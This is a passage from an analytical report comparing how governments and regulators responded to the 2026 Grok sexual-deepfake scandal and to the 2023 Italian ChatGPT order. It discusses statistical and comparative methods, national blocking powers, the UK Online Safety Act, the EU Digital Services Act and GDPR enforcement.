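The final share depends on how censoring is handled. Dropping the United States would make it 2 in 10, or 0.20, while assuming that the country did nothing until day 46 would make it 3 in 11, or 0.27. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of 0.23 lies between the two because it includes the two weeks of records for the United States and requires no assumption about what the country did in the weeks after.

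With only eleven jurisdictions, the usual 95 per cent range around the value for day 13 is wide, from roughly 0.16 to 0.75. That range also assumes a random sample of countries, but Hendrix and Jahangir chose theirs largely because officials there had said or done something.

The method also assumes that censored countries and those that remain are equally likely to act. This is reasonable when a tracker stops for every country on the same day, but less so when a country's record ends because its government has lost interest.

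If we count blocks instead, the curve levels off at 0.80, because three of the 15 jurisdictions on Cyprus Mail's list blocked Grok. Some of the other twelve might have blocked it with more time, but others probably never would have, and the curve doesn't show which are which. Larger studies often compare how likely different types of country are to act in a given period, but that requires far more actions than one scandal produces.

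### Is the scandal a natural experiment?

In a natural experiment, circumstances rather than researchers expose comparable groups to different conditions. In London in the 1850s, two companies supplied water to houses in the same streets, and one of them drew it from a stretch of the Thames polluted with sewage. The physician John Snow could compare cholera deaths among their customers because the households were otherwise much alike.

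The Grok scandal only partly resembles Snow's study. The same product from the same company did the same kind of harm in many countries within a few weeks, so differences in the product can't explain why governments responded differently. But Snow could also compare against households with cleaner water, while the scandal reached every country where people freely use X. China and other countries that already block X were less exposed, but their governments had no decision left to make about access.

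Comparing countries therefore can't show how much the scandal changed government behaviour. Comparing a government's behaviour over time gives some indication. Indonesia and Malaysia both blocked Grok within ten days of the first international reports, and few people would doubt that the scandal prompted the blocks.

Indonesia and Britain were reacting to the same scandal, which makes their responses easier to compare. But the two countries already differed in their blocking powers, wealth, religion and relations with the United States, and any of these might explain why they reacted differently. In that respect, the comparison is like any other between two unlike countries.

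Even that advantage is smaller than it looks, because some countries had more victims than others and nobody has counted them by country. Fontana and colleagues recorded the apparent gender and public role of the people in the images they studied, but not where they lived. They also found that 170 users who made repeated requests accounted for 56 per cent of the cases, and the nine most active for 20 per cent. Their data cover February and March, but if January was similar, a few users could have determined how many victims a small country had. A government that moved quickly because many of its citizens were victims would then look the same in the data as one that moves quickly on everything.

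Countries also watch one another, so their decisions may not be independent. *Philippine authorities scrutinize Grok AI over deepfake misuse allegations* (MLex, 2026) reports that on 16 January the Philippine ministry said it was monitoring international action against Grok. The three countries that blocked Grok are the only Southeast Asian countries on Cyprus Mail's list of 15. If all 15 had been equally likely to block and had decided separately, the chance of the three blocks falling on exactly those countries would be 1 in 455. If Indonesia decided and the other two followed, there was only one independent decision, and the chance of its falling in Southeast Asia was 1 in 5. The blocks are strong evidence of a regional cause if the countries decided separately, but almost none if two of them followed Indonesia.

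Conditions changed halfway through, when X announced its main restrictions on 14 January (day 12), giving governments less reason to act. Even so, Canada acted on day 13, Brazil issued its warning on day 18, and the Commission opened its case on day 24.

Only the Philippines imposed a block after day 12. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, raised the possibility of a court order against X on day 10. Ofcom had been investigating for two days when X announced the change. These dates are consistent with Britain being unwilling to impose a block, but also with its procedure being too slow to impose one before the company gave way.

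The change also affected countries differently. According to Cyprus Mail, X used location to block people in "jurisdictions where it's illegal" from generating images of people in revealing clothing, but did not name those jurisdictions. The problem may therefore have shrunk more in countries with strict laws, giving them less reason to act. A comparison after day 12 could make strict laws appear to cause inaction.

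### Comparing a few countries closely

With so few countries, researchers often choose them deliberately. In a most-similar comparison, they pick two countries that are alike in most respects but reacted differently, then look for a difference that could explain why. Britain and Australia are a plausible pair. Both are parliamentary democracies with a legal system of English origin, a specialised online safety regulator and a close alliance with the United States. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on day 10. Australia's regulator said on day 5 that it was assessing reported images under its image-based abuse scheme, but had taken no clear formal step against the company by day 14.

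Ofcom was examining the company's precautions, while the Australian regulator was judging individual images, which suggests that the law explains their different responses. But Ofcom was also under more open political pressure. Kendall had said on 9 January that an update from the regulator should come in "days, not weeks". Because the two countries differed in both law and political pressure, comparing them alone can't show which difference mattered.

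The opposite approach is to compare unlike countries that reacted in the same way and look for what they share. In *Grok*, Trajano (2026) applies this approach to the three blocks. Trajano doubts that religious conservatism explains why Indonesia and Malaysia, which have Muslim majorities, acted like the mostly Catholic Philippines, since other religious societies did not act as forcefully. Trajano points instead to political incentives, concern for reputation, and earlier experience. All three governments had already restricted platforms over matters such as pornography and gambling, and had the legal and practical tools ready. The commentary doesn't name the religious societies that held back, so that part of the argument is hard to check. It also doesn't discuss governments with similar experience that chose not to block, such as India, which banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps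 in 2020.

Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in 1987, makes this kind of reasoning systematic. The researcher picks an outcome and a few conditions, and codes each country as having or lacking each condition. A truth table then lists every possible combination of conditions, and the researcher looks for combinations where every country shows the outcome. The example uses five countries and two conditions.

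| Government can order a block without a court | Muslim majority | Countries | Blocked Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Indonesia, Malaysia | Yes |
| Yes | No | Philippines, India | Philippines yes, India no |
| No | No | Britain | No |
| No | Yes | None | Unknown |

Two measures summarise the result. Consistency is the share of countries with a condition that also show the outcome, here a quick block. Four countries have the power to block without a court and three of them used it, so consistency is 0.75. Coverage is the share of countries with the outcome that also have the condition. All three countries that blocked quickly have this power, so coverage is 1. In this small set, the power looks necessary for a quick block but not sufficient. Having a Muslim majority has a consistency of 1, but its coverage is only two out of three.

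The second row is a contradiction, because two countries with the same conditions behaved differently. The researcher then has to add a condition or code the existing ones more finely. Indian law, for instance, allows government blocking orders only on listed grounds such as security and public order, and a plain "yes" hides that limit. Fuzzy-set analysis, a version of QCA, allows scores between 0 and 1 for such cases.

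Each added condition doubles the number of rows in the truth table. Three conditions make eight rows and five make 32, most of which would be empty with only a dozen countries. A single country's decision can also change the results. The consistency of the first condition would have been 1 if India had blocked Grok, and 0.5 if the Philippines had not. QCA can show that an explanation fits the cases or fails on one of them, but a good fit among five countries may be a coincidence.

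### Missing scandals and missing countries

Grok is a natural case to study because so many governments reacted to it, but choosing cases this way introduces bias. Someone who looked only at scandals of this size would conclude that governments usually respond to harmful AI within two weeks. Dedicated websites and apps for undressing people in photographs existed before Grok's surge, and the studies that Fontana and colleagues review cover dozens of them, but none caused a comparable wave of national blocks. To find out what makes governments act, researchers also need to study incidents that did similar harm but got little reaction. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) compares similar incidents that did and did not receive responses.

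But quiet incidents are hard to find. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes a series of filters between a harm and its entry in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm and recognise AI as its cause, and later filters depend on factors such as disclosure and media interest. Because a case must pass every filter, the biases multiply. In an invented example with four filters, a dramatic case with English-speaking victims that has an 80 per cent chance of passing each one reaches the database 41 per cent of the time, while a case with a 50 per cent chance at each gets there 6 per cent of the time. The paper's own example of a case that would probably be missed is a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country.

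The large catalogues share this weakness. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which draws on three of them, notes that they rely mostly on English-language reporting. According to *From Incidents to Insights*, media reports in the AI Incident Database are almost exclusively in English, and the number of reports on an incident is a poor measure of attention because one keen contributor can submit many. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that the people who submit and review incidents have their own biases, and recommends regular audits.

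The OECD's monitor has a wider reach, but it adds articles to an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to end up as a separate event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The Philippine ban, for instance, has its own entry, *Philippines Bans Grok AI Over Child Safety and Deepfake Concerns* (2026). Counting incidents by country in such data would make a country look more harmed because its government took more action.

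Trackers of government action also have gaps. Hendrix and Jahangir's eleven jurisdictions include neither Japan nor the Philippines, although both acted within the period covered. According to *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* (Fritz and Giardini, 2025), Digital Policy Alert covers more than 50 markets but added Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and five other African countries only in February 2025. Its records for those countries may therefore be thin for the ChatGPT actions of 2023 and the first weeks of DeepSeek. Of Southeast Asia's eleven countries, Cyprus Mail lists only the three that blocked Grok. The other eight may have done nothing, or may have written letters that no international news agency reported. Searching official gazettes and the local press in the national language would show what happened in some of these cases, but few trackers can afford to do so.

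Studying several incidents lets researchers compare each country with itself, since many of the same governments faced ChatGPT in 2023, DeepSeek in 2025 and Grok in 2026. Italy's privacy authority ordered a stop to ChatGPT but responded to the Grok images by warning that such edits could break privacy law and, in some cases, criminal law. The authority's independence and the EU's privacy regulation were the same both times, so neither can explain the difference alone. But the three incidents involved different products and kinds of harm, and DeepSeek comes from a different country than the other two. These differences, which don't arise when comparing responses to a single incident, could also explain why a government's reactions changed.

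## How much do existing legal powers decide?

All three governments that blocked Grok in January 2026 did so without going to court. In Britain, Ofcom needs a judge's approval to have a site blocked, and it had not asked for it by the time X restricted Grok. This fits the theory that governments act fast when a law already lets one office act alone. Testing the theory means comparing how much evidence each office needed before it could act, whether the company had a right to reply first, and when a judge became involved.

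| System | Who can order a nationwide block | What has to come first | When a judge decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | The communications ministry | The ministry's own finding that a service contains or facilitates banned content | Afterwards, if someone sues |
| Malaysia | The communications regulator, through internet providers | A suspected offence on the network | Afterwards, if someone sues |
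| Britain | A court, at Ofcom's request | Evidence of serious, continuing non-compliance and of significant harm | Before the block |
| European Union | A court in the country where the company has its EU base, after a request from the Commission | A lasting breach that causes serious harm and that other powers have failed to stop | Before the block |
| United States | No office has a general power | Not applicable | Before any binding order against the company |

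### Blocking first in Indonesia and Malaysia

A 2016 amendment to Indonesia's law on electronic information lets the government cut access to unlawful content, and the *Regulation of the Minister of Communication and Informatics* (2020) sets out the procedure. The regulation defines electronic information broadly enough to include text, voices, pictures and photographs. According to a legal analysis by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2021), it applies to private online services that people in Indonesia can reach, including social media, search engines, games and online shops. A chatbot that edits pictures fell under the regulation without any change in the law.

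The ministry can block a service on two grounds. The first is failure to comply with a takedown notice, which gives the operator 24 hours to remove the content, or four hours for urgent material such as child pornography, according to Hogan Lovells' *Indonesian regulator set clearer terms for internet platforms* (2021). The second is Article 9, which requires operators to ensure that their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread banned content. An operator that breaches it also risks being blocked, according to Legal Literacy's *Komdigi Temporarily Suspends Access to Grok on X*.

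The ministry cited Article 9 when it blocked Grok, RRI reported. This let it object to missing safeguards without having to list pictures that X had refused to delete. It also put the burden of proof on the company, because the government wanted platforms to prove that they had adequate safeguards, according to ANTARA. Ofcom, by contrast, has to find evidence that X lacked them.

Indonesian officials also had less to prove about the images. The country's 2008 pornography law bans making and distributing pornography, largely regardless of whether the person shown agreed. British law on sharing intimate images depends on consent, which is hard to judge from a picture.

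Indonesia's Constitutional Court has allowed the government to block online content without first issuing a written decision. A journalist and an association of independent journalists had asked the court to require a written decision before any block, after the government blocked the journalist's news site about Papua. The court refused in October 2021. According to *The Summary of the Decision of Case Number 81/PUU-XVIII/2020* (2021), it reasoned that unlawful content spreads faster than officials can write a decision, and that anyone harmed by a block can object and sue afterwards. Two dissenting judges accepted the power itself but wanted the government to give a written or digital explanation with each block.

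The court's argument about speed applies better to a single web page than to Grok. Blocking a page stops Indonesians from reading it, but blocking the chatbot in Indonesia did not stop people abroad from making fake pictures of Indonesians and posting them on X, which stayed open.

Malaysia's regulator blocks online services through internet providers. Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 makes it an offence to send obscene or grossly offensive content over a network, and section 263 requires licensed providers to help prevent offences on their networks. The regulator can therefore get a service blocked by writing to the providers, without first proving an offence in court. The lawyer Foong Cheng Leong described the power this way in Free Malaysia Today's *MCMC can block Telegram access under its Act, says lawyer* (2023), adding that section 263 sets no penalty for providers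 that refuse. They presumably comply because they depend on the regulator for their licences.

X got more chance to respond than section 263 requires. Wong (2026) reports in *Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards* that the regulator blocked Grok only after assessing two replies from the company, and that it presented the block as temporary while legal proceedings continued.

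The regulator announced the block as its own decision, but the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, said he had ordered it after receiving the regulator's report, according to Bernama (2026). Both offices were part of the executive, and neither had to persuade anyone outside it.

Malaysia had also introduced licences for social media and messaging services from January 2025. ARTICLE 19 (2024) and other groups objected that the scheme would increase control over online speech. X did not hold a licence, but this did not affect the block because the internet providers were licensed.

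### Ofcom's longer route

Ofcom can start a case as freely as the Indonesian ministry can. It did not need a court's permission to write to X or open an investigation, and the legal hurdles come after those steps.

A week after opening the case, Ofcom sent X requests for information that X had to answer accurately, completely and on time, or risk a fine. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke its duties, it issues a provisional notice of contravention, which sets out its views and evidence. X can then reply in full before Ofcom makes a final decision. Ofcom cannot fine X for the breach or order it to change its service until it makes that decision. Ofcom said in February that such investigations typically take months.

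Ofcom's investigation into X has not been quick. In February, Ofcom confirmed in its reply to a freedom of information request, *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, that it had issued no contravention notice to X or xAI. In October the case was still open and had not reached a provisional notice, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). By then Ofcom had set aside the parts about protecting children from pornography to concentrate on X's duties concerning illegal content. It did this after X fixed a fault that had let some accounts see restricted material without an age check.

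The scope of the case helps to explain the delay. Ofcom set out to examine X's risk assessments, whether the company had taken suitable steps to keep illegal images from British users, and whether it had removed such images quickly. To answer these questions, a regulator needs the company's internal documents as well as the images, and its findings must withstand a legal challenge.

Separately from this sequence, Ofcom can ask a court for an order blocking a site or making payment firms and advertisers withdraw from it. The court can grant an interim order only if this is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at Essex University, told the BBC that Ofcom could apply straight away, but only in "rare circumstances", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*.

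The Online Safety Act did not force Ofcom to finish its investigation before going to court, but Ofcom's practice is more cautious than the Act requires. It had told the operator of a suicide forum that it would apply to a court soon after the deadline for replying to a provisional decision if the breaches continued. With X, it had not reached a provisional decision when the company restricted Grok. The need for a judge's approval made a British block harder to get, but Ofcom's judgment about when to apply also mattered.

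### Chatbots the British Act does not cover

The Online Safety Act also left out part of the problem. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act broadly covers three kinds of service: those where users share content with one another, search services, and those that publish pornography. A chatbot falls outside the Act altogether if it meets all three of these conditions:

- people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users;
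- it does not search several websites or databases to answer them;
- it cannot generate pornography.

Even when the Act covers a chatbot, much of the chatbot's output falls outside it. Pictures that the chatbot makes without searching the internet are generally covered only if users can share them with other users of the chatbot, or if they are pornographic. For pornography, the Act requires an age check that keeps children out.

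Ofcom's powers therefore differed between Grok on X and Grok's own app. When a user on X asked the Grok account to undress a woman and Grok posted the result in the thread, X's duties covered the picture because other users could see it. If the same user made the same picture privately in Grok's app, Ofcom could not investigate its creation. It could only consider whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks, and by 3 February it had not decided whether to open a case. Ofcom said any further powers were a matter for the government and Parliament.

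In January, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, told the technology secretary in a letter that the Act did not explicitly cover generative AI and that making an intimate image without sharing it was not yet an offence, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. Parliament had already passed the offence, but ministers did not bring it into force until 6 February, after the scandal. The government also promised to criminalise the supply of "nudification" tools, as Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026) reports.

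The theory about one office acting alone doesn't account for differences in which services the law covers. Indonesia's regulation covers almost any online service that facilitates banned content, so the ministry did not have to determine what kind of service Grok was. A British official who could block sites at will would still have needed a law that applied to the standalone app.

### The Commission's unused shortcut

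Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms have to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their services, including the spread of illegal content. The European Commission is therefore examining much the same question as Ofcom, namely what X knew and did before the harm. According to *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026), X also has to give the Commission a special risk assessment of Grok's functions.

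After opening formal proceedings, the Commission gathers evidence. If it suspects a breach, it sends the company preliminary findings. The company can inspect the file and reply, and the Commission can then fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can also end a case by accepting binding commitments from the company. It needs no judge at any of these stages, though the company can appeal to the EU's courts afterwards. The Commission opened an earlier case against X in December 2023, sent preliminary findings on part of it in July 2024 and took until December 2025 to impose a €120 million fine.

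A block is much harder. The Commission must first have used all its other powers without ending the breach, and the breach must be causing serious harm and involve a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The Commission can then ask the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base (Ireland, for X) to seek a temporary restriction from a national court.

But in urgent cases, where users risk serious damage, the Act lets the Commission order interim measures without a judge's approval, based on an initial view that the company broke the law. It could, for example, have told X to switch off image editing in the EU while the investigation ran. An official said in January that there would be no interim measures, although Bellissens notes that the Commission may still impose measures if X does not change the service significantly.

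The EU therefore fits the theory poorly. One EU office could have acted quickly and alone against the feature that caused the harm. It chose the ordinary procedure instead and opened its case two weeks after Ofcom, which has to go to court for its strongest measures.

### Many American offices and no central one

The United States has no federal regulator that supervises social media platforms for safety as Ofcom does. The closest federal law was the Take It Down Act of May 2025. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) explain in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* that it bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove such images when someone reports them. They contrast it with the British Act, which gives a regulator power over how platforms manage risk in general.

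The American law's criminal ban applied at once, but platforms had a year, until May 2026, to set up a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, therefore could not yet enforce the removal requirement against X in January 2026. Prosecutors could use the criminal ban, but it fits a person who publishes an image more easily than a company whose chatbot posts one on request, so the Justice Department's focus on individual offenders has a legal explanation as well as a political one.

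State law filled some of the gap. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that 48 states had laws on intimate image abuse by 2023. A state attorney general can open an investigation without anyone's approval, as California's did. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* describes that inquiry as similar to Ofcom's. But to make a company change its product, an attorney general normally has to sue and convince a judge, or negotiate a settlement.

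Being able to act alone was not enough to make American states move early and in large numbers. California acted on day 12, but most of the 35 attorneys general who objected to the images took the milder step of signing a joint letter on day 21.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also studied how the new federal law affected the sharing of fake sexual images. The House of Representatives passed the bill in April 2025, and a large deepfake site shut down a week later. The researchers followed three websites from November 2024 to September 2025 and used the sites' other pornographic sections to estimate how much fake material people would have posted without these events. Posting afterwards stayed at or above the estimate, and the researchers found no sign that the sites were taking material down. The data cannot separate the effect of the bill from that of the shutdown, and they end before the removal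 duty took effect. Still, the results suggest that a ban has little effect on such sites until someone enforces it.

### Which bodies already had a hold on the company

States may also respond to AI through bodies that already have power over the firms involved. The best evidence comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which covers the EU and 19 countries that have no developer of the most advanced models, including Britain, France, India, Japan, Canada, Australia and Brazil. It identifies 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that deal with general-purpose AI and records which public bodies they name.

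Of 144 bodies found to have a role in AI, 113 existed before they took it on. Most of these were ministries or sector regulators, and only nine of the 144 were dedicated AI regulators. About 48 per cent of the 144 held enforcement powers, but only four of the 31 created for AI did, and one of those four exists only in a Kenyan bill. None of the national AI safety institutes could force a company to do anything.

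Schwab and colleagues suggest that a regulator's existing relationship with a firm makes even weak rules effective. In their clearest example, banks follow financial supervisors' guidance on AI, although it is not legally binding, because the supervisor already has each bank on its register and will raise the matter at the next meeting.

The Grok case seems to strongly support the idea that existing legal powers shape how countries respond. The nine jurisdictions that took formal action in January did so through ministries, communications regulators, prosecutors, a state attorney general, a privacy commissioner and the European Commission, none of which was created for AI.

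But that result was likely in any case. If 48 per cent of the 144 bodies have enforcement powers, that is about 69 bodies, 65 of which existed before they took on a role in AI. Nine bodies drawn at random from the 69 would all come from those 65 more than half the time. The pattern shows that bodies created to deal with AI rarely have enforcement powers, but it is weak evidence of whether governments prefer regulators that know the company.

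The British case is more informative because it allows a comparison within one scandal. Ofcom could open a full investigation into X, which it already supervised as a social network, but not into xAI's standalone app. Schwab and colleagues make the general point that a rule borrowed from another field applies only to the events it was written for. All twelve of Britain's binding provisions in their data come from two laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

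Malaysia is evidence against this idea, since it blocked Grok quickly without holding X to a licence. Japan also complicates the idea. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", largely because they want to keep selling to the government. Yet X had not replied a week after the Cabinet Office sent its written request. Informal pressure may work less well on a foreign company that depends little on government contracts, though one week without a reply is weak evidence.

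Older laws also help explain why nobody stopped Grok earlier. Of the 127 prohibitions Schwab and colleagues recorded, 90 forbid a way of using AI, 24 forbid something a system can do, and 13 forbid a harmful result. Regulators can test a system's capabilities before its release, but they can punish misuse only after it happens. More than half of the prohibitions do not name anyone to look for breaches.

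The study is limited evidence about incidents because it codes legal texts rather than what governments did in any scandal. It also leaves out Indonesia, Malaysia and the United States, and its countries are not a random sample. Schwab and colleagues offer the reliance on older institutions only as a hypothesis for further research.

### Powers that governments did not use

Malaysia has acted at different speeds under the same law, section 263. In 2018 the regulator used it to block pages showing election results almost as soon as the results came in, according to SoyaCincau's *MCMC's reason to ban undi.info raises some serious questions* (2018). It gave the gaming platform Steam 24 hours to disable an offensive game before temporarily blocking the platform. In 2023 the minister asked the regulator to consider action against the messaging service Telegram, but the regulator did not block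 it. With Grok, the regulator acted after eight days and two rounds of letters. The legal power was much the same each time, so the differences must come from something else, such as how urgent the government thought the matter was and how willing the company was to talk.

Obscenity is not among the grounds on which Indian law allows a blocking order, so India is a less clear example than it first seems of a government that had the power to block and held back. The notice of 2 January instead relied on the "due diligence" rules for platforms. A platform that breaks these rules can lose its legal protection against liability for what its users post. That threat works more slowly than a block, but it is much more damaging to a company that wants to stay in the country.

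If India were recorded as lacking the relevant power, the rule would hold for all five countries in the earlier truth table, since every government with the power would have used it. Adding France would break the rule again. French police can order internet providers to block sites with child abuse images if the host does not remove them within 24 hours, and no judge has to approve. The state's reporting service received complaints about Grok on 2 January, but France did not block it. The power may be a bad fit for a chatbot inside a social network, because it is meant for blocking particular sites. With so few countries, the result can depend on what counts as having the power.

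Even the governments that blocked Grok chose to leave the rest of X open, though their legal powers were broad enough to block it too.

Experience in using legal powers may matter as well as the powers themselves, as Trajano argues about the three Southeast Asian governments. Indonesia had already used the 2020 regulation against well-known companies. In 2022 it blocked the payment service PayPal for failing to register, according to The Jakarta Post's *The state cannot on its own govern the entire internet* (2022). Officials who have done this before know the procedure and know that the public will tolerate it.

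The effects of practice and legal power are hard to separate, though, because governments that want to control the internet write laws that let them do so. Indonesia's ministry drafted the regulation it later used against Grok. The law and the quick block may both come from the same political preference, in which case giving Ofcom an identical power would not make Britain behave like Indonesia. The best test would be a country whose law changed while its government stayed the same, but the Grok scandal includes no such case.

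Existing legal powers seem to explain which governments could block Grok within two weeks. They explain much less about which governments reacted first, since India and France reacted before any of the governments that blocked it. Writing a letter or opening a file requires little legal authority in any country.

### Easy blocking and censorship

The features that made the Grok blocks quick also make it easy to silence critics. In 2008 the Malaysian regulator told all 21 of the country's internet providers to block the political website Malaysia Today, according to The Star's *ISPs ordered to cut access to Malaysia Today website* (2008). A newspaper obtained a purported copy of the letter behind the 2018 election block, which targeted a page of vote counts. The copy gave national stability and public order as reasons and cited section 233, the same section later cited against Grok's fake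 pornography.

Critics raised the same concern about Indonesia's regulation well before the Grok incident. Human Rights Watch (2021) and other groups urged the minister to repeal it, saying it gave officials "overly broad powers" over content and user data. Human Rights Watch also called it "a tool for censorship". The journalist who went to the Constitutional Court had lost access to his own news site under the blocking power the regulation implements.

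Fahmi defended Malaysia's blocks in Newswav's *Govt's website blocks target illegal content, not media organisations, says Fahmi*, arguing that they depend on complaints and a legal assessment and do not target criticism of the government. But the government's own regulator makes that assessment, and nobody independent checks it before a site is blocked. ARTICLE 19's *Malaysia* proposes abolishing section 263 and requiring a court order before a host has to remove content.

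A court order need not take months. British judges can grant interim blocks, and Ofcom has spent most of the time in its case gathering evidence about X's duties. The two dissenting judges in Indonesia suggested an even lighter safeguard, a written reason sent with the block. This would have taken the ministry little time in January, since it published its reasons the day it blocked Grok.

Quick blocks can also be easy to reverse. Malaysia restored Grok after a meeting with X on 21 January (Wong, 2026, *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures*). Indonesia restored it under supervision after X made a written commitment (RRI, 2026, *Indonesia's Government Closely Monitors Grok on Social Media*). X could negotiate because it is a large company with staff to send to meetings and a product the governments were willing to let back in. A small news site has much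 less to offer, and suing after the block may be its only remedy.

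## Why do regulators applying the same privacy law act differently?

Comparing European Union countries can help show how much depends on the officials who apply a privacy law, because these countries share one, unlike Indonesia and Britain. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, applies in every member state and gives all data protection authorities the same basic powers. They can demand information, order a company to change how it uses personal data or to stop using it, and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. In spring 2023 several of these authorities had similar worries about ChatGPT, but only the Italian one, the Garante, ordered a stop.

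### The Italian order and ChatGPT's return

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later confirmed that the fault might also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. According to its final decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante opened the case on its own initiative after press reports about the fault.

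The investigation soon went beyond the leak. The press release Garante Privacy's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023) gives four legal objections:

- OpenAI did not tell users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it was doing with the data.
- It appeared to have no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. The GDPR requires one, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own.
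- ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about real people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.
- OpenAI's terms limited the service to people aged 13 and over, but it did not check anyone's age, so children could receive unsuitable answers.

All four problems dated from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The leak brought them to the regulator's attention.

On 30 March the Garante's president, acting alone under an internal rule for urgent cases, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy and gave it 20 days to report what it had done to comply. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy on 31 March, although the order did not tell internet providers to block anything. The company told AFP that it believed ChatGPT complied with the law.

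The Garante seems to have wanted negotiations more than a ban, as a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (Mukherjee, Pollina and More, 2023, *Italy's ChatGPT ban attracts EU privacy regulators*). OpenAI could have asked a civil court in Rome to overturn the order, but its representatives met the regulator by video on 5 April instead, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April for the service to return (Garante Privacy, 2023, *ChatGPT*).

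OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met those seven requirements, and ChatGPT came back after about four weeks. The company had published a notice about how it trained its models and given Europeans a form to object to the use of their data. People could also ask it to delete false information about them, but Clyde & Co's *ChatGPT faces further investigation from the EU and Beyond* (2023) notes that OpenAI said it could not yet correct such errors. New users had to enter a date of birth, and the system turned away anyone who gave an age under 13, though a child could still enter a false date.

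The remaining two conditions caused more trouble. One required a proper age check, for which OpenAI proposed using an outside company in September. The other required an information campaign in the Italian media, with content the Garante had approved in advance. On 15 May OpenAI placed newspaper advertisements and an interview with its chief technology officer without getting this approval. The Garante objected three days later and eventually included the campaign among the breaches it punished.

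### What the other authorities did

Regulators elsewhere had the same news and applied the same law. Mukherjee and colleagues reported on 3 April that Sweden's authority had no plan to ban ChatGPT and had not contacted the Garante. The table shows how the other authorities reacted over the following weeks.

| Country | Position by 3 April | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Has received no complaint but may investigate | Opens a preliminary investigation on 13 April |
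| France | Asks the Garante about the basis for its order | Announces on 13 April that it is examining five complaints |
| Germany | Federal commissioner says a block is possible | Hesse and Baden-Württemberg announce questions to OpenAI on 19 and 24 April |
| Ireland | Contacts the Garante and promises to coordinate | Commissioner warns against rushed bans on 20 April |

Spain's data protection authority had also asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, to make ChatGPT a priority for joint action (Cañedo and Rodriguez Castro, 2023, *Spain initiates pre-investigative proceedings against OpenAI, owner of ChatGPT*).

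Germany has a federal privacy commissioner and a separate authority in each state, and these authorities differed in their responses. IAPP's *German state DPA floats ChatGPT ban, Ireland's DPC urges deep consideration* reports that Dieter Kugelmann, the commissioner in Rhineland-Palatinate, said a ban on ChatGPT was under consideration. The commissioner in Hesse said he shared the Garante's concerns but warned against "hasty assessments" and wanted more information from OpenAI first. On 1 June he sent the company a further questionnaire, with answers due by the end of the month.

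Hesse and Italy agreed on the likely legal problems but disagreed about what a regulator should do while it investigates whether a company has broken the law. Italy stopped the processing and then asked for explanations, while Hesse asked its questions first and let the service run in the meantime.

Governments generally preferred Hesse's approach. Italy's deputy prime minister called the Garante's order "excessive", and a German government spokesman said a ban was unnecessary. France's digital minister also opposed blocking (Blocman, 2023, *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies*). This opposition doesn't easily explain why Italy acted and the others did not, because the Garante faced similar criticism at home.

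### Why Italy could act alone

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main office in the EU deals mainly with the privacy authority of the country where that office is. This lead authority investigates and drafts the decision, and the other authorities concerned can comment and object. Google, Meta and Apple have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads most cases against them.

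In March 2023 OpenAI had a representative in Europe but no office, so it had no lead authority and each national authority could act on its own territory. That explains why Italy could go first without asking the Irish regulator, but not why Italy was the only one. France, Spain, Sweden and the German states had the same freedom.

OpenAI had registered an Irish subsidiary on 24 March, six days before the Italian order. Registration alone did not make the subsidiary OpenAI's EU establishment, because the GDPR requires an office that does real business through stable arrangements, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains. The Irish authority did not recognise it as one until 15 February 2024.

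Other authorities can sometimes act even when a case has a lead authority. Article 66 of the GDPR allows any authority concerned to take temporary measures on its own territory if people's rights need urgent protection, though the one-stop shop makes acting alone harder to justify.

### How the Italian fine fell

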